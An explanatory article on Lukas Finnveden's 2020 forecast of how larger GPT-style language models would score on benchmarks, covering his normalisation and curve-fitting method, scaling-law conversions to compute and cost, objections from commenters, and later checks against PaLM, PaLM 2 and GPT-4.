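# Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-N benchmark performance

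## How the 2020 extrapolation was built from GPT-3's results

In 2020 Lukas Finnveden published a long post on the forum LessWrong forecasting how well larger versions of GPT-3 would do on standard tests of language ability. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI had described earlier that year, is a language model, a program that predicts text. "GPT-N" stood for larger models of the same kind that didn't exist yet. Finnveden returned to the forecast in 2022 and 2023 to check how accurate it was.

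For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes and gave them all the same tests. The smallest had 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The largest, which is the one people usually mean by GPT-3, had 175 billion. On most tests, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, so Finnveden could extend the trends to estimate how a much larger model would score and how much computation it would take to get close to the best possible score.

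A language model reads text as tokens, which are word fragments, with about 1.4 tokens to a word. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better. The fourth of the eight GPT-3 models had a loss of about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in nine for the correct token.

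Researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Each training token takes about six FLOP per parameter, two to make the prediction and roughly four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The last input is the scaling law, a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its parameters, data or compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along smooth power laws. With ample data, doubling the parameters reduces the loss to about 95 per cent of its previous value.

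Scaling laws forecast only loss, and it's hard to tell how capable a model with a loss of 1.5 would be. Test scores are easier to interpret, but no scaling law predicted them. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) used the eight GPT-3 models to estimate how scores depend on loss, then used the Kaplan scaling laws to estimate how much compute it would take to reach a given loss.

### Why the scores aren't plotted against size

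Brown and colleagues plotted test scores against model size. Finnveden thought this was a bad basis for a forecast, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. That was barely enough for the 175-billion-parameter model, but far more than anyone seeking the lowest loss for a given budget would have used for the 125-million-parameter model.

The small models' scores are therefore high for their size. A line through those points starts too high and rises too slowly, so extending it would underestimate the next generation of models, provided their developers split computation sensibly between model size and data.

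Plotting performance against loss avoids this problem. If extra data makes a small model better at predicting text, its loss is lower and its point sits further along the axis. Finnveden read the eight models' losses off a chart in the GPT-3 paper.

### Putting different tests on one scale

The main forecast uses only few-shot scores. In few-shot testing, the model gets some solved examples in its prompt, typically 10 to 100, and then a new question, without being retrained for the task. Brown and colleagues also tested with one example and with none, but the few-shot scores rose fastest with model size.

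Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories:

- translation
- answering factual questions from memory
- common-sense reasoning
- reading comprehension
- completing a passage
- working out what a pronoun refers to
- SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight language tests
- analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- arithmetic
- unscrambling words
- ANLI, a set of questions about whether one statement follows from another, which people wrote specifically to fool language models

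The headline trend is an average over categories rather than individual tests. Arithmetic has 10 tests, against an average of about 4.5 per category, and its scores rise sharply at the largest model. In a plain average of all the tests, that jump makes overall progress look as if it's speeding up. Averaging by category removes most of this effect, but it gives the single SAT test as much weight as all of SuperGLUE. Finnveden called this better but "hardly ideal", which seems fair.

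The categories also need a common scale, since 50 per cent is worthless on a question with two options and respectable on one with five. Finnveden rescaled each score like this:

normalised score = (accuracy − guessing) / (maximum − guessing)

Guessing means answering at random or always giving the most common answer. The maximum is an assumption. Where the GPT-3 paper reported a human score, Finnveden set the maximum about 5 per cent above it. Translation is scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Finnveden had no good figure for the maximum BLEU score and guessed 55.

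Take Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school: who did? There are two options, so guessing gets 50 per cent. Humans score 94.0, which puts the assumed maximum at about 99. With fifty solved examples in its prompt, the largest GPT-3 model got 77.7 per cent, and its normalised score is (77.7 − 50) / (99 − 50), or 0.57. Here are all eight, with the accuracies that Brown and colleagues reported:

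| Parameters | Few-shot accuracy on Winogrande (%) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 51.3 | 0.03 |
| 350 million | 52.6 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 57.5 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | 59.1 | 0.19 |
| 2.7 billion | 62.6 | 0.26 |
| 6.7 billion | 67.4 | 0.36 |
| 13 billion | 70.0 | 0.41 |
| 175 billion | 77.7 | 0.57 |

Accuracy rises a lot in the last step, but model size also grows thirteenfold, compared with two- or threefold in the other steps. Per doubling of size, accuracy rises by about 2 percentage points in that step, compared with an average of nearly 3 in the earlier ones. Because of this gap in size, the right-hand end of every curve depends on a single model.

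The extrapolation also depends on the assumed maximum score. If Finnveden had used the human score as the maximum, GPT-3's score would have been 0.63 instead of 0.57, and the end of the curve would have looked closer.

Another flaw in the data is that OpenAI tried to remove the test questions from the training text, but a bug left some of them in. Brown and colleagues later found that this had little effect on most tests, though they marked a few results as suspect.

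### Straight lines and S-curves

Finnveden then plotted the normalised scores against the loss, using a logarithmic scale for convenience. Loss follows power laws in parameters, data and compute, so its logarithm is linear in the logarithm of each. The same horizontal axis can therefore also be labelled in parameters or FLOP without changing the shape of the curves.

On this chart, the curves for most categories start at similar heights and rise at similar rates, and most are nearly straight. This is partly because researchers pick tests that are neither trivial nor impossible for current models. Finnveden still found it interesting that such different tasks produced such similar curves.

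Arithmetic, unscrambling and ANLI don't fit the pattern, because their scores stay flat for most of the range and then rise sharply. The 13-billion-parameter model could add or subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, while the 175-billion-parameter model got every two-digit addition right and 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. On ANLI, every model except the largest scored at chance.

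Finnveden expected benchmark performance to follow an S-curve, with models starting at chance level, improving quickly as they pick up workable heuristics, then slowly approaching the maximum score. A straight line can't hold forever because it eventually exceeds that maximum. But with noisy data, it's very hard to tell where an S-curve will bend until there are plenty of points beyond the bend. There were hardly any in 2020, so Finnveden fitted both a straight line and an S-curve.

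The S-curve was a sigmoid running from 0 to 1, steepest at exactly one half. Written in terms of the loss L, a curve of that kind is

score = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^k)

where H is the loss at which the score reaches one half and k sets the steepness. When the loss is far below H, the remaining shortfall, 1 − score, is close to (L/H)^k, which is a power law. That is an argument for the shape, because error rates in machine learning do tend to shrink as power laws of compute, data and size. (Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) later reported an S-curve too, for overall performance against scale.)

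Finnveden treated the sigmoids as the more sensible median guess. The straight lines might be accurate up to a score of about 0.9, but progress would probably slow before then, so the lines would reach the higher milestones too early. The sigmoids start to bend almost at once, whereas the real curves still looked straight and might stay straight until 0.8 or 0.9. Finnveden therefore thought the sigmoids were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, but added that this was speculation and could go either way.

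Fixing the curve's steepest point at one half is a strong assumption. It makes the top of the curve a mirror image of the bottom, so how fast models improve at first determines how fast they approach perfection. On Winogrande, seven of the eight points lie in the bottom half, so the data provide very little evidence about the top.

Finnveden did not fit straight lines to arithmetic, unscrambling or ANLI, whose results were clearly not linear, but kept all three in the overall average. When fitting sigmoids, Finnveden left only ANLI without a separate curve, because its results had barely begun to rise and there was little to fit.

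### From loss to parameters, tokens and FLOP

The forecast so far gives the loss a model needs to reach a given score. Converting that loss into a compute budget requires a scaling law, and Kaplan and colleagues had published two that looked suitable.

The compute-optimal law gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, assuming unlimited data and the best choice of model size. The data-limited law gives the loss of a model with N parameters after it has learned all it can from D tokens, repeated as often as necessary. Compute is the quantity being forecast, which seems to favor the compute-optimal law, but the two laws contradict each other once models get big enough.

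Under the compute-optimal law, most extra compute should go into model size. Ten times the compute means about five times the parameters and only about twice the tokens. But a limited amount of text limits how far the loss can fall, however big the model is. As compute C grows, the law predicts that loss falls as C^−0.05, while data that grows this slowly allows it to fall only as about C^−0.03. The two curves eventually cross, and beyond that point the law predicts losses lower than the data can support. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out, put the crossing near 10^12 parameters, and warned that the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way.

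Finnveden gave what seemed the best explanation of the crossing. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer passes over the same text, and the compute-optimal law reflects that saving. The saving must end once models need only one pass. After that, the data-limited law should take over, with each token used once and training requiring 6ND of compute. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested instead that the crossing marks the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text. Finnveden bet that progress would continue but require more compute.

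The data-limited law is

L = [ (Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D ]^αD

with the fitted constants αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10^13 parameters and Dc = 1.8 × 10^13 tokens. The N term is the penalty for a small model and the D term the penalty for too little data. What split between N and D gives the lowest loss for a fixed budget 6ND?

Hold the product ND fixed at some value K, so that D = K/N. The bracket becomes (Nc/N)^r + Dc × N/K, where r = αN/αD, about 0.74. As N grows the size penalty shrinks and the data penalty grows. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives r × (Nc/N)^r = Dc/D, and rearranging gives

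D = Dc × (αD/αN) × (N/Nc)^(αN/αD)

So the best amount of data grows as the 0.74 power of model size. Putting this back into the law and solving for each quantity gives the conversions that the forecast needs:

N ≈ 1.35 × 10^14 / L^13.2

D ≈ 4.24 × 10^13 / L^9.7

A model with 10^12 parameters, for example, would be nearly six times GPT-3's size. Its N/Nc is 1/64, which is about 0.046 when raised to the power 0.74. Multiplying that by αD/αN, which is 1.36, and by Dc gives about 1.1 × 10^12 training tokens. Training would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.1 × 10^12, or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about twenty times what GPT-3 took. The predicted loss is 1.45.

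The same formula supports the complaint about plotting against size. It gives about 310 billion tokens for a model with 175 billion parameters, which is almost exactly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But it gives only about 1.5 billion for the model with 125 million parameters, which OpenAI trained on two hundred times that many.

Together, the two conversions make the FLOP needed proportional to 1/L^22.9, so ten times the compute lowers the loss L by only about 10 per cent. This is why the forecast has to use orders of magnitude.

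These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments they are based on. The largest model that Kaplan and colleagues used had 1.5 billion parameters, and their largest dataset had 23 billion tokens. A model with 10^12 parameters is more than six hundred times larger, and its dataset is nearly fifty times larger. The Kaplan paper also gives a second set of constants, fitted slightly differently, which makes Finnveden's FLOP estimates 2 to 5 times higher. GPT-3 itself took about 6 times more compute than the method predicts for its loss, because it was still small enough to benefit from several passes over its data. Finnveden took that factor of 6 as a likely upper limit on how far the method would underestimate compute.

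The crossing point, the loss at which the two laws require equal compute, is even less certain. The constants Finnveden used put it at around 40 trillion parameters, while the alternative set puts it at 0.6 trillion. This matters little to the extrapolation because Finnveden applied the data-limited law along the whole axis, and the crossing only marks where that law should start to be the more accurate of the two.

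The choice of scaling law mattered more. Training data grows as the 0.42 power of compute under the law Finnveden chose, compared with the 0.27 power under the compute-optimal law. When a reader later tried to redo the forecast from the plain compute-optimal curve, Finnveden (2022) objected on this ground in the comments on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*. Data grows even faster, in proportion to parameters, under the Chinchilla laws, which DeepMind published in 2022 and which replaced Kaplan's in the 2023 update.

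### The assumption about loss

The extrapolation assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on the tests, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is huge and trained on much less. If the small one were systematically better or worse at arithmetic or reading comprehension, despite predicting text equally well, the method would fail. This matters because the scores come mostly from small models trained on far too much data for their size, while the forecast is about large models trained on just enough.

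Finnveden was "quite happy" to make this assumption because loss seemed an excellent predictor of test performance, and he hoped oddities on single tests would average out. The method gives each category its own curve, so it doesn't require all tasks to improve at the same speed.

Brown and colleagues provided some support for this in 2020, when they found that lower loss went with better scores across a broad range of tasks. Kaplan and colleagues had been more cautious a few months earlier. They said the link between loss and real language tasks still needed to be investigated, and warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

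GPT-3's results couldn't show whether two models with the same loss would perform equally well on benchmarks if they differed in size and amount of training data. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, and each size had a different loss, so there were no such pairs to compare.

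## What the 2020 post predicted, and the first objections

GPT-3 scored about as well as the trend in the seven smaller models suggested it would. Finnveden thought this made both a sudden stop in improvement and a sudden leap from scaling alone less likely. Performance on arithmetic and unscrambling did leap, but Finnveden thought these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick. A developer could still cause a jump by suddenly spending far more on training, as OpenAI arguably had with GPT-3.

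### How much compute, and what it would cost

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* mainly forecasts how much compute a model would need to get close to the best possible scores on these tests. To work out what that compute would cost, Finnveden took an estimate of compute per dollar from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the world. He doubled the estimate to 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, reasoning that models like GPT-3 use their chips efficiently.

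Dividing GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP by 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar gives $1.3 million. The first four rows of the table multiply that by powers of ten, and the last two apply Finnveden's rough allowances for progress.

| Forecast for near-best scores | Training compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden would be somewhat surprised to see them | 100 times GPT-3's (3 × 10^25 FLOP) | $130 million |
| Roughly the earliest they are likely | 1,000 times (3 × 10^26 FLOP) | $1.3 billion |
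| They might arrive | 10,000 times (3 × 10^27 FLOP) | $13 billion |
| More likely than not | 100,000 to 1 million times (3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP) | $130 billion to $1.3 trillion |
| More likely than not, allowing for better software and possible bottlenecks | About ten times less than the row above | $10–100 billion |
| The same, at the hardware prices of 5 to 10 years later | As in the row above | $1–10 billion |

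Finnveden didn't say what score counts as near-best, so anyone checking the forecast has to choose one. On Winogrande, the pronoun test, a model that matched people would have a normalised score of 0.90.

Google had about $130 billion in cash at the time, so an increase of five orders of magnitude would have used up all of it. The fall to $1–10 billion depends on hardware becoming about ten times cheaper in 5 to 10 years. Prices had fallen that much every three or four years over the previous four or five decades, but only once in the previous twelve years. Cotra's best guess was that the next tenfold fall would take eight or nine years. Finnveden thought it could be faster if chips became more specialised.

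### Text, running costs and better algorithms

The formulas for the best split between model size and data also give the amount of text these models would need. At 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, the best split is about 9 trillion parameters and 6 trillion tokens. At 100,000 to a million times that compute, it is 130 to 480 trillion parameters and 40 to 110 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over 1 trillion tokens.

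Finnveden looked for more sources of training data. Google's search index might contain 10 to 100 times as many words as Common Crawl, though probably of lower quality. Google Books had over 40 million titles, which at 90,000 words each comes to about 4 trillion words. Speech on YouTube would add only about a trillion, but training on the video could add much more. Some companies had private emails and documents.

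He concluded that developers could collect at least ten times as much data as Common Crawl if it was profitable enough. Beyond that, poorer data might make training up to ten times more expensive. Ten times Common Crawl is enough for the 1,000-fold model but only about a quarter of what the 100,000-fold model needs. The "more likely than not" forecast therefore depends on the sources he was less sure about.

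Big models also cost more to run. OpenAI charged one cent for 250 GPT-3 tokens, or about 180 words. If the price rises in proportion to model size, it reaches one cent per word at about 31 trillion parameters, which is like paying someone $10 an hour to read or write 15 words a minute. At 130 to 480 trillion parameters, the price would be roughly 4 to 15 cents per word, compared with the 3 to 30 cents that freelance writers typically charged. Finnveden thought such prices could rule out many small, menial tasks if the model was still worse than people at everything.

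Cheaper hardware lowers the price per word even if developers spend all the savings on bigger training runs. Training compute grows as the 1.74 power of model size, so ten times the compute makes the model about 3.8 times bigger. If each operation costs a tenth as much, the price per word for that bigger model still falls by a factor of about 2.7. Finnveden expected a price of less than a cent per word once better hardware and algorithms had cut running costs at least tenfold.

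Algorithms could also change the forecast. Finnveden said he wouldn't be surprised if new designs or training methods made models 10 to 100 times more compute-efficient within five years. He took only about one order of magnitude off the forecast because he also allowed for bottlenecks such as data.

### What near-best scores would mean

Finnveden wasn't much impressed by a high score on a single benchmark, because models often achieve one by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. Many test designers had tried to prevent this by removing questions that an earlier model could answer, which makes a test harder but also less like ordinary language.

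A single model that matched human performance on almost all the tests, with at most 100 examples of each, would be much more impressive. It would have seen too few examples to learn each dataset's quirks, and it could probably handle many other tasks of similar difficulty.

Finnveden expected that developers could quite easily adapt such a model to the jobs that Cotra had listed as suitable for this kind of AI:

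- customer service and telemarketing
- personal-assistant work, such as scheduling and booking restaurants
- research-assistant work, such as copy-editing, finding citations and writing routine code

For customer service, Cotra suggested training a language model on web text, training it further on transcripts of real calls, and then having it predict what the representative would say next. Ratings from customers or supervisors would guide further improvement. She thought methods like this could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 per cent of the economically valuable work people do.

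Finnveden thought near-best scores would be "more than sufficient" for these tasks, though companies might take years to put the systems into use. Such scores probably wouldn't be enough to automate most economic work. No score on these tests would be much direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas.

Other people disagreed about what such scores would show. In a discussion of similar curves, one commenter gave a 25 per cent chance that a model highly skilled at all the tasks would have acquired those skills by developing general intelligence. Another put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, and thought the tasks were so easy that a model could achieve superhuman scores without transforming the world.

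### The comparison with the human brain

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, and when somebody could afford that much. Transformative AI roughly means AI with as much impact as the industrial revolution. The estimates start from several biological quantities, or anchors, including the computing power of the brain and the amount of computation in evolution. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, these anchors together get 90 per cent of the weight, and the other 10 per cent covers the possibility that they're all much too low.

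The anchors with the most weight treat a transformative model as a large neural network of the current type:

1. The brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. An AI would probably be less efficient, so Cotra allowed ten times as much, 10^16.
2. At human speed, typical networks perform between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Taking about 30 gives a median of 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.
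3. A scaling law gives the number of training samples that a network of that size needs.
4. Multiplying the number of samples by the length of each one, and by the FLOP per second, gives the training compute.

As a formula, that is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per second of experience at human speed, P is the number of parameters, and K and α come from the scaling law. H is the horizon length, which is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For GPT-3 it's a single token, or about a quarter of a second of human reading. For a model that has to learn long-term planning, it might be years.

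Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and called this the biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on the horizon, the median estimate runs from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. To turn compute into dates, the report then forecasts hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later reported that it had underestimated how fast effective compute would grow.)

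In this model, a longer horizon increases the compute needed for training but not the size of the network. So if the benchmark curves show how big a network has to be to match people at one-token tasks, they also show the size needed for all other tasks. The formulas above put Finnveden's "more likely than not" range at 130 to 480 trillion parameters, which includes Cotra's median of 300 trillion. Finnveden took the match as "some evidence for the median being roughly right", although he wasn't sure that horizon length was a coherent idea.

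Asya Bergal reviewed the post in February 2021 for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest edited by the researcher Rohin Shah. Bergal put the benchmark estimate at about 10^15 parameters and found it "quite noteworthy" that this was so close to the brain-based estimate. The closeness made Bergal more confident that numbers in that range were right for human-like abilities. Bergal also wanted someone to work out which benchmark scores would be enough to automate particular jobs, and suspected that much automation would arrive suddenly, once a system was fairly general.

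Finnveden and Cotra reached their parameter counts in different ways, so the scaling laws that both forecasts use can't explain why the counts agree. Finnveden needed a scaling law to convert loss into parameters, while Cotra estimated the parameter count from the brain and from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. She used a scaling law only afterwards, to estimate the training data. The shared laws would, however, make a match in training compute less informative.

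Even so, it's weak evidence. The report's 80 per cent interval runs from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 parameters. A number picked at random from that range on a logarithmic scale would be within a factor of three of the median about one time in seven. Finnveden had also read the draft before publishing, so he knew the brain-based figure.

The comparison also assumes that near-best scores on these tests amount to human-level ability at short tasks. The tests cover only a small fraction of such tasks, so the real requirement could be higher. But researchers might find a much better method than scaling up GPT-3. Overall, Finnveden thought his approach was slightly more likely to overestimate than underestimate the parameters needed.

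### Objections in the comments

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who worked in natural language processing, the field that produces these benchmarks. The commenter argued that matching the human score on a test is much easier than matching human ability. The people who label the questions often disagree about the answers, especially when judging whether one sentence follows from another, because the sentences are ambiguous and come without context. A model that picks any plausible answer can score as well as a person. The human score is therefore a noise ceiling, above which the test can't distinguish better models from worse ones.

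Google's T5 model, after extra training on the tasks, had already roughly matched people on SuperGLUE without being anywhere near transformative. The objection also affects the curves, because Finnveden set the maximum about 5 per cent above the human score. If noise in the labels makes the highest achievable score lower than that, even a perfect model would never reach the maximum of 1.

The researcher preferred tests in which people slightly alter a question to see whether the model's answer changes as it should, or search for questions that people get right and the model gets wrong. Models do much worse on these tests. Even ANLI, GPT-3's worst category, was easier than a test designed to fool GPT-3 would have been, because the workers who wrote its questions were trying to fool earlier models. GPT-3's small improvement on ANLI might have disappeared if the questions had been aimed at GPT-3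 itself.

Finnveden agreed that beating people on every question anyone could invent would be much harder, but he didn't think AI had to do that to matter. Humans and machines are built so differently that each will be worse at some things. Computers beat the best humans at chess in the 1990s, but for years afterwards a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone. Someone who required computers to be better in every situation would have dated their victory at chess at least 20 years too late.

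They also disagreed about reliability. The researcher pointed out that a model inside a larger software system must be almost flawless, because one wrong output can cause failures elsewhere. Finnveden accepted this for self-driving cars, but thought an error rate of 0.1 to 1 per cent was fine for many other tasks. Someone who orders a cheap item every day, for example, would get the wrong one about once a year. He also guessed that a score of 90 per cent on these deliberately difficult tests would mean at least 99 per cent in ordinary use. The researcher rejected this, having seen models with high scores on an older test give inconsistent answers to easy questions within five minutes.

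The researcher also saw accountability as an obstacle, because judges, and to a lesser extent people in most jobs, have to give reasons for their decisions and answer for them. A journalist has to decide what is news and which sources to trust, which is hard to reduce to inputs and outputs. Finnveden doubted that accountability would hold back most automation, since people had already adopted many machines that can't explain themselves. The researcher replied that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular rule and fix it.

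Finnveden agreed that GPT-3 with six more orders of magnitude of compute couldn't do journalism, management or accounting as well as a person, and that showing a very powerful model ten examples wouldn't be enough to automate any job. But he maintained that if dozens of benchmarks reached near-best scores in 2022 rather than 2032, people should change their expectations about AI. That claim is much weaker than saying the scores measure readiness for work, and it's hard to dispute.

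Another commenter offered a different explanation for the sudden jumps in arithmetic and unscrambling. GPT-3's software groups digits and letters into tokens before the model processes them. Almost 96 per cent of four-digit numbers become two tokens, but the split doesn't always fall in the same place. The model has to learn which digits each token stands for before it can learn to add them. The commenter predicted that if developers fed in digits and letters one at a time, scores would rise much more smoothly, and far smaller models would do as well as GPT-3.

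## The checks against PaLM, PaLM 2, GPT-4 and later models

The first test of the forecast came in April 2022, when Google described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Training it on 780 billion tokens took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3 took. Finnveden immediately added PaLM's scores to the old chart.

*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* still used the sigmoids fitted to the GPT-3 models alone, so PaLM's scores did not affect the curves. Google hadn't reported PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and data using the Kaplan laws. These laws suited PaLM because Google had split its compute between parameters and training tokens much as they recommend, which for 540 billion parameters means about 720 billion tokens.

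PaLM scored above the trend on SuperGLUE and matched it on common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. It scored below the trend on completing passages, solving pronoun puzzles and answering factual questions. ANLI scores rose a lot, but Finnveden thought this wasn't very surprising if scores follow an S-curve. The average matched the trend, but he gave this little weight because the average counts every category equally, however robust its tests are.

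He also thought it was slightly disappointing that PaLM was on trend, because two years had passed since GPT-3 and Google said it had made some improvements to the training method. A model with better algorithms should beat a curve drawn through 2020 models, so PaLM looked more like it had underperformed.

However, the chart may understate PaLM's performance relative to the curves, because it places the GPT-3 models by their measured loss and PaLM by its predicted loss. GPT-3's loss was worse than the Kaplan laws predict, so its point sits where they would put a model with a sixth of its compute. PaLM's point isn't shifted in this way, so the two models look about fifty times apart in compute when the real gap is eightfold. Finnveden pointed out that the gap looked too big. If PaLM's loss was also worse than predicted, its point belongs further left, where its scores would look better against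 the curves.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists PaLM's few-shot score on Winogrande as 85.1 per cent, against 77.7 for GPT-3. That is a gain of about 2.5 percentage points per doubling of compute, slightly faster than the 2 points per doubling between the two largest GPT-3 models. Yet pronoun puzzles, which include Winogrande, were among the categories that came out below trend.

### How the Chinchilla laws moved the forecast

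The Kaplan laws were already out of date by the time of this check. About a week earlier, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) had reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a model twice as big needs twice as much text, based on more than 400 models they trained at DeepMind on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. To test this, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher and about four times the data. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

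The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher had between one and two, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and PaLM had 1.4. The law itself is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of text, and the other two terms are the reducible loss. As in the Kaplan formula, one is a penalty for a small model and the other is a penalty for too little data. For PaLM, these penalties are about 0.04 and 0.19, respectively.

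For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the data term, so the two terms should be nearly equal. PaLM had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model with 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. The size term would then have been 0.07 and the data term 0.13, for a reducible loss of 0.20 instead of 0.23.

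The rule and the formula don't agree exactly. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the best ratio stays constant only if the two exponents are nearly equal. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio rises with compute, reaching about 107 tokens per parameter for PaLM's compute. But the reducible loss at that ratio is 0.19, so following the simpler rule raises the loss very little.

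Finnveden couldn't at first convert the forecast to the Chinchilla scaling laws, because their losses aren't comparable to those in the Kaplan laws. The two papers used different text and split it into tokens differently. For PaLM, the Kaplan laws predict a loss of about 1.52, which is below the lowest loss the Chinchilla formula allows.

In the 2023 update, Finnveden got around this by converting through parameters and tokens:

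1. Take the measured loss of each GPT-3 model.
2. Use the Kaplan laws to find the most economical combination of parameters and tokens that gives that loss.
3. Put those two numbers into the Chinchilla formula.

Entering each model's real size and its 300 billion tokens would have been simpler, but it would have overrated the small models, which probably didn't have the right training settings to benefit from so much text. The two methods' compute estimates differ by a factor of about 4 at the low end and 1.6 for GPT-3. The conversion assumes that OpenAI and DeepMind were about equally good at training models when they split compute in the same way.

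The average reached 90 per cent of the maximum at about 10^28 FLOP on the old axis and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP on the new one. This twentyfold reduction involved no new test scores. At the 2020 post's hardware prices, it lowers the cost from about $42 billion to $2 billion.

The same discovery raised Cotra's estimate. Her main method bases the model's size on the brain, and the Chinchilla laws require far more data at that size. Finnveden reran his copy of her model in the comments on the PaLM post. He raised the exponent linking data to parameters from 0.8 to 1, and the data for a trillion-parameter model from about 160 billion samples to 21 trillion. These changes raised the median compute estimate by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

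The agreement that had impressed Finnveden and Bergal in 2020 no longer holds. Under the Kaplan laws, 10^28 FLOP corresponds to a model with about 65 trillion parameters, within a factor of five of Cotra's brain-based median of 300 trillion. Under the 20-to-1 rule, 5 × 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 2 trillion parameters. The benchmark-based estimate is now more than a hundred times smaller than Cotra's, so the earlier match depended on a scaling law that turned out to be wrong.

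### PaLM 2 and GPT-4

By May 2023 there were two more models to check, and neither company had said how large its model was. For Google's PaLM 2, Finnveden relied on a leak reported by CNBC, which gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. That is only about 11 tokens per parameter, which is below the ideal ratio, so he bounded its performance using two models with the ideal ratio. PaLM 2 should be at least as good as a model trained on the same amount of text with the ideal number of parameters, which would take 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It should be no better than a 340-billion-parameter model trained on the ideal amount of text, which would take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

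Google had reported PaLM 2's scores with one solved example in the prompt, so Finnveden redrew the chart with one-shot scores for every model. PaLM 2's average was slightly above the trend at the lower bound and slightly below it at the upper bound. Most categories were on the same side of the trend as they had been for PaLM.

The average combines very uneven changes on individual benchmarks. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) lists one-shot scores for PaLM and the largest PaLM 2. On the first round of ANLI, the score rose from 52.6 to 73.1 per cent. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage, it rose from 83.6 to 86.8. On Winogrande, it fell from 83.7 to 83.0.

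For GPT-4, Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 63 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks on the chart. The normalised scores below were calculated for this report, with a maximum of 99 for Winogrande and 100 for the rest. ARC consists of school science questions. DROP tests reading comprehension with some arithmetic and gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

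| Test | GPT-4's score | Normalised score | Against Finnveden's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 96.3 | 0.95 | Above |
| HellaSwag | 95.3 | 0.94 | On |
| DROP | 80.9 | 0.81 | Below |
| Winogrande | 87.5 | 0.77 | Below |

GPT-4's average performance was again on trend. Finnveden had expected better algorithms and fine-tuning to put the model above the trend, so he thought it had perhaps slightly underperformed.

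A reader concluded from the GPT-4 chart that 95 per cent of the maximum was less than two orders of magnitude away. Finnveden preferred the chart showing all the benchmarks but only GPT-3 and PaLM, on which 90 per cent was about one order of magnitude away and 95 per cent about three. The 5 × 10^26 figure for 90 per cent is 25 times GPT-4's estimated compute, which is about 1.4 orders of magnitude, so "about one" rounds down generously.

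The PaLM check is the cleanest of the three. Finnveden fitted its curves only to older models, on an axis he had chosen more than a year earlier, and the only weak point was that PaLM's loss was inferred. In 2023 he added PaLM to the fit and changed the axis, but he still left PaLM 2 and GPT-4 out of the fit used to judge them. Their positions on the axis came from a leak and an outside estimate. PaLM 2's bounds fell on either side of the trend, so its result could hardly count against the trend. One unusual test makes up a quarter of GPT-4's average.

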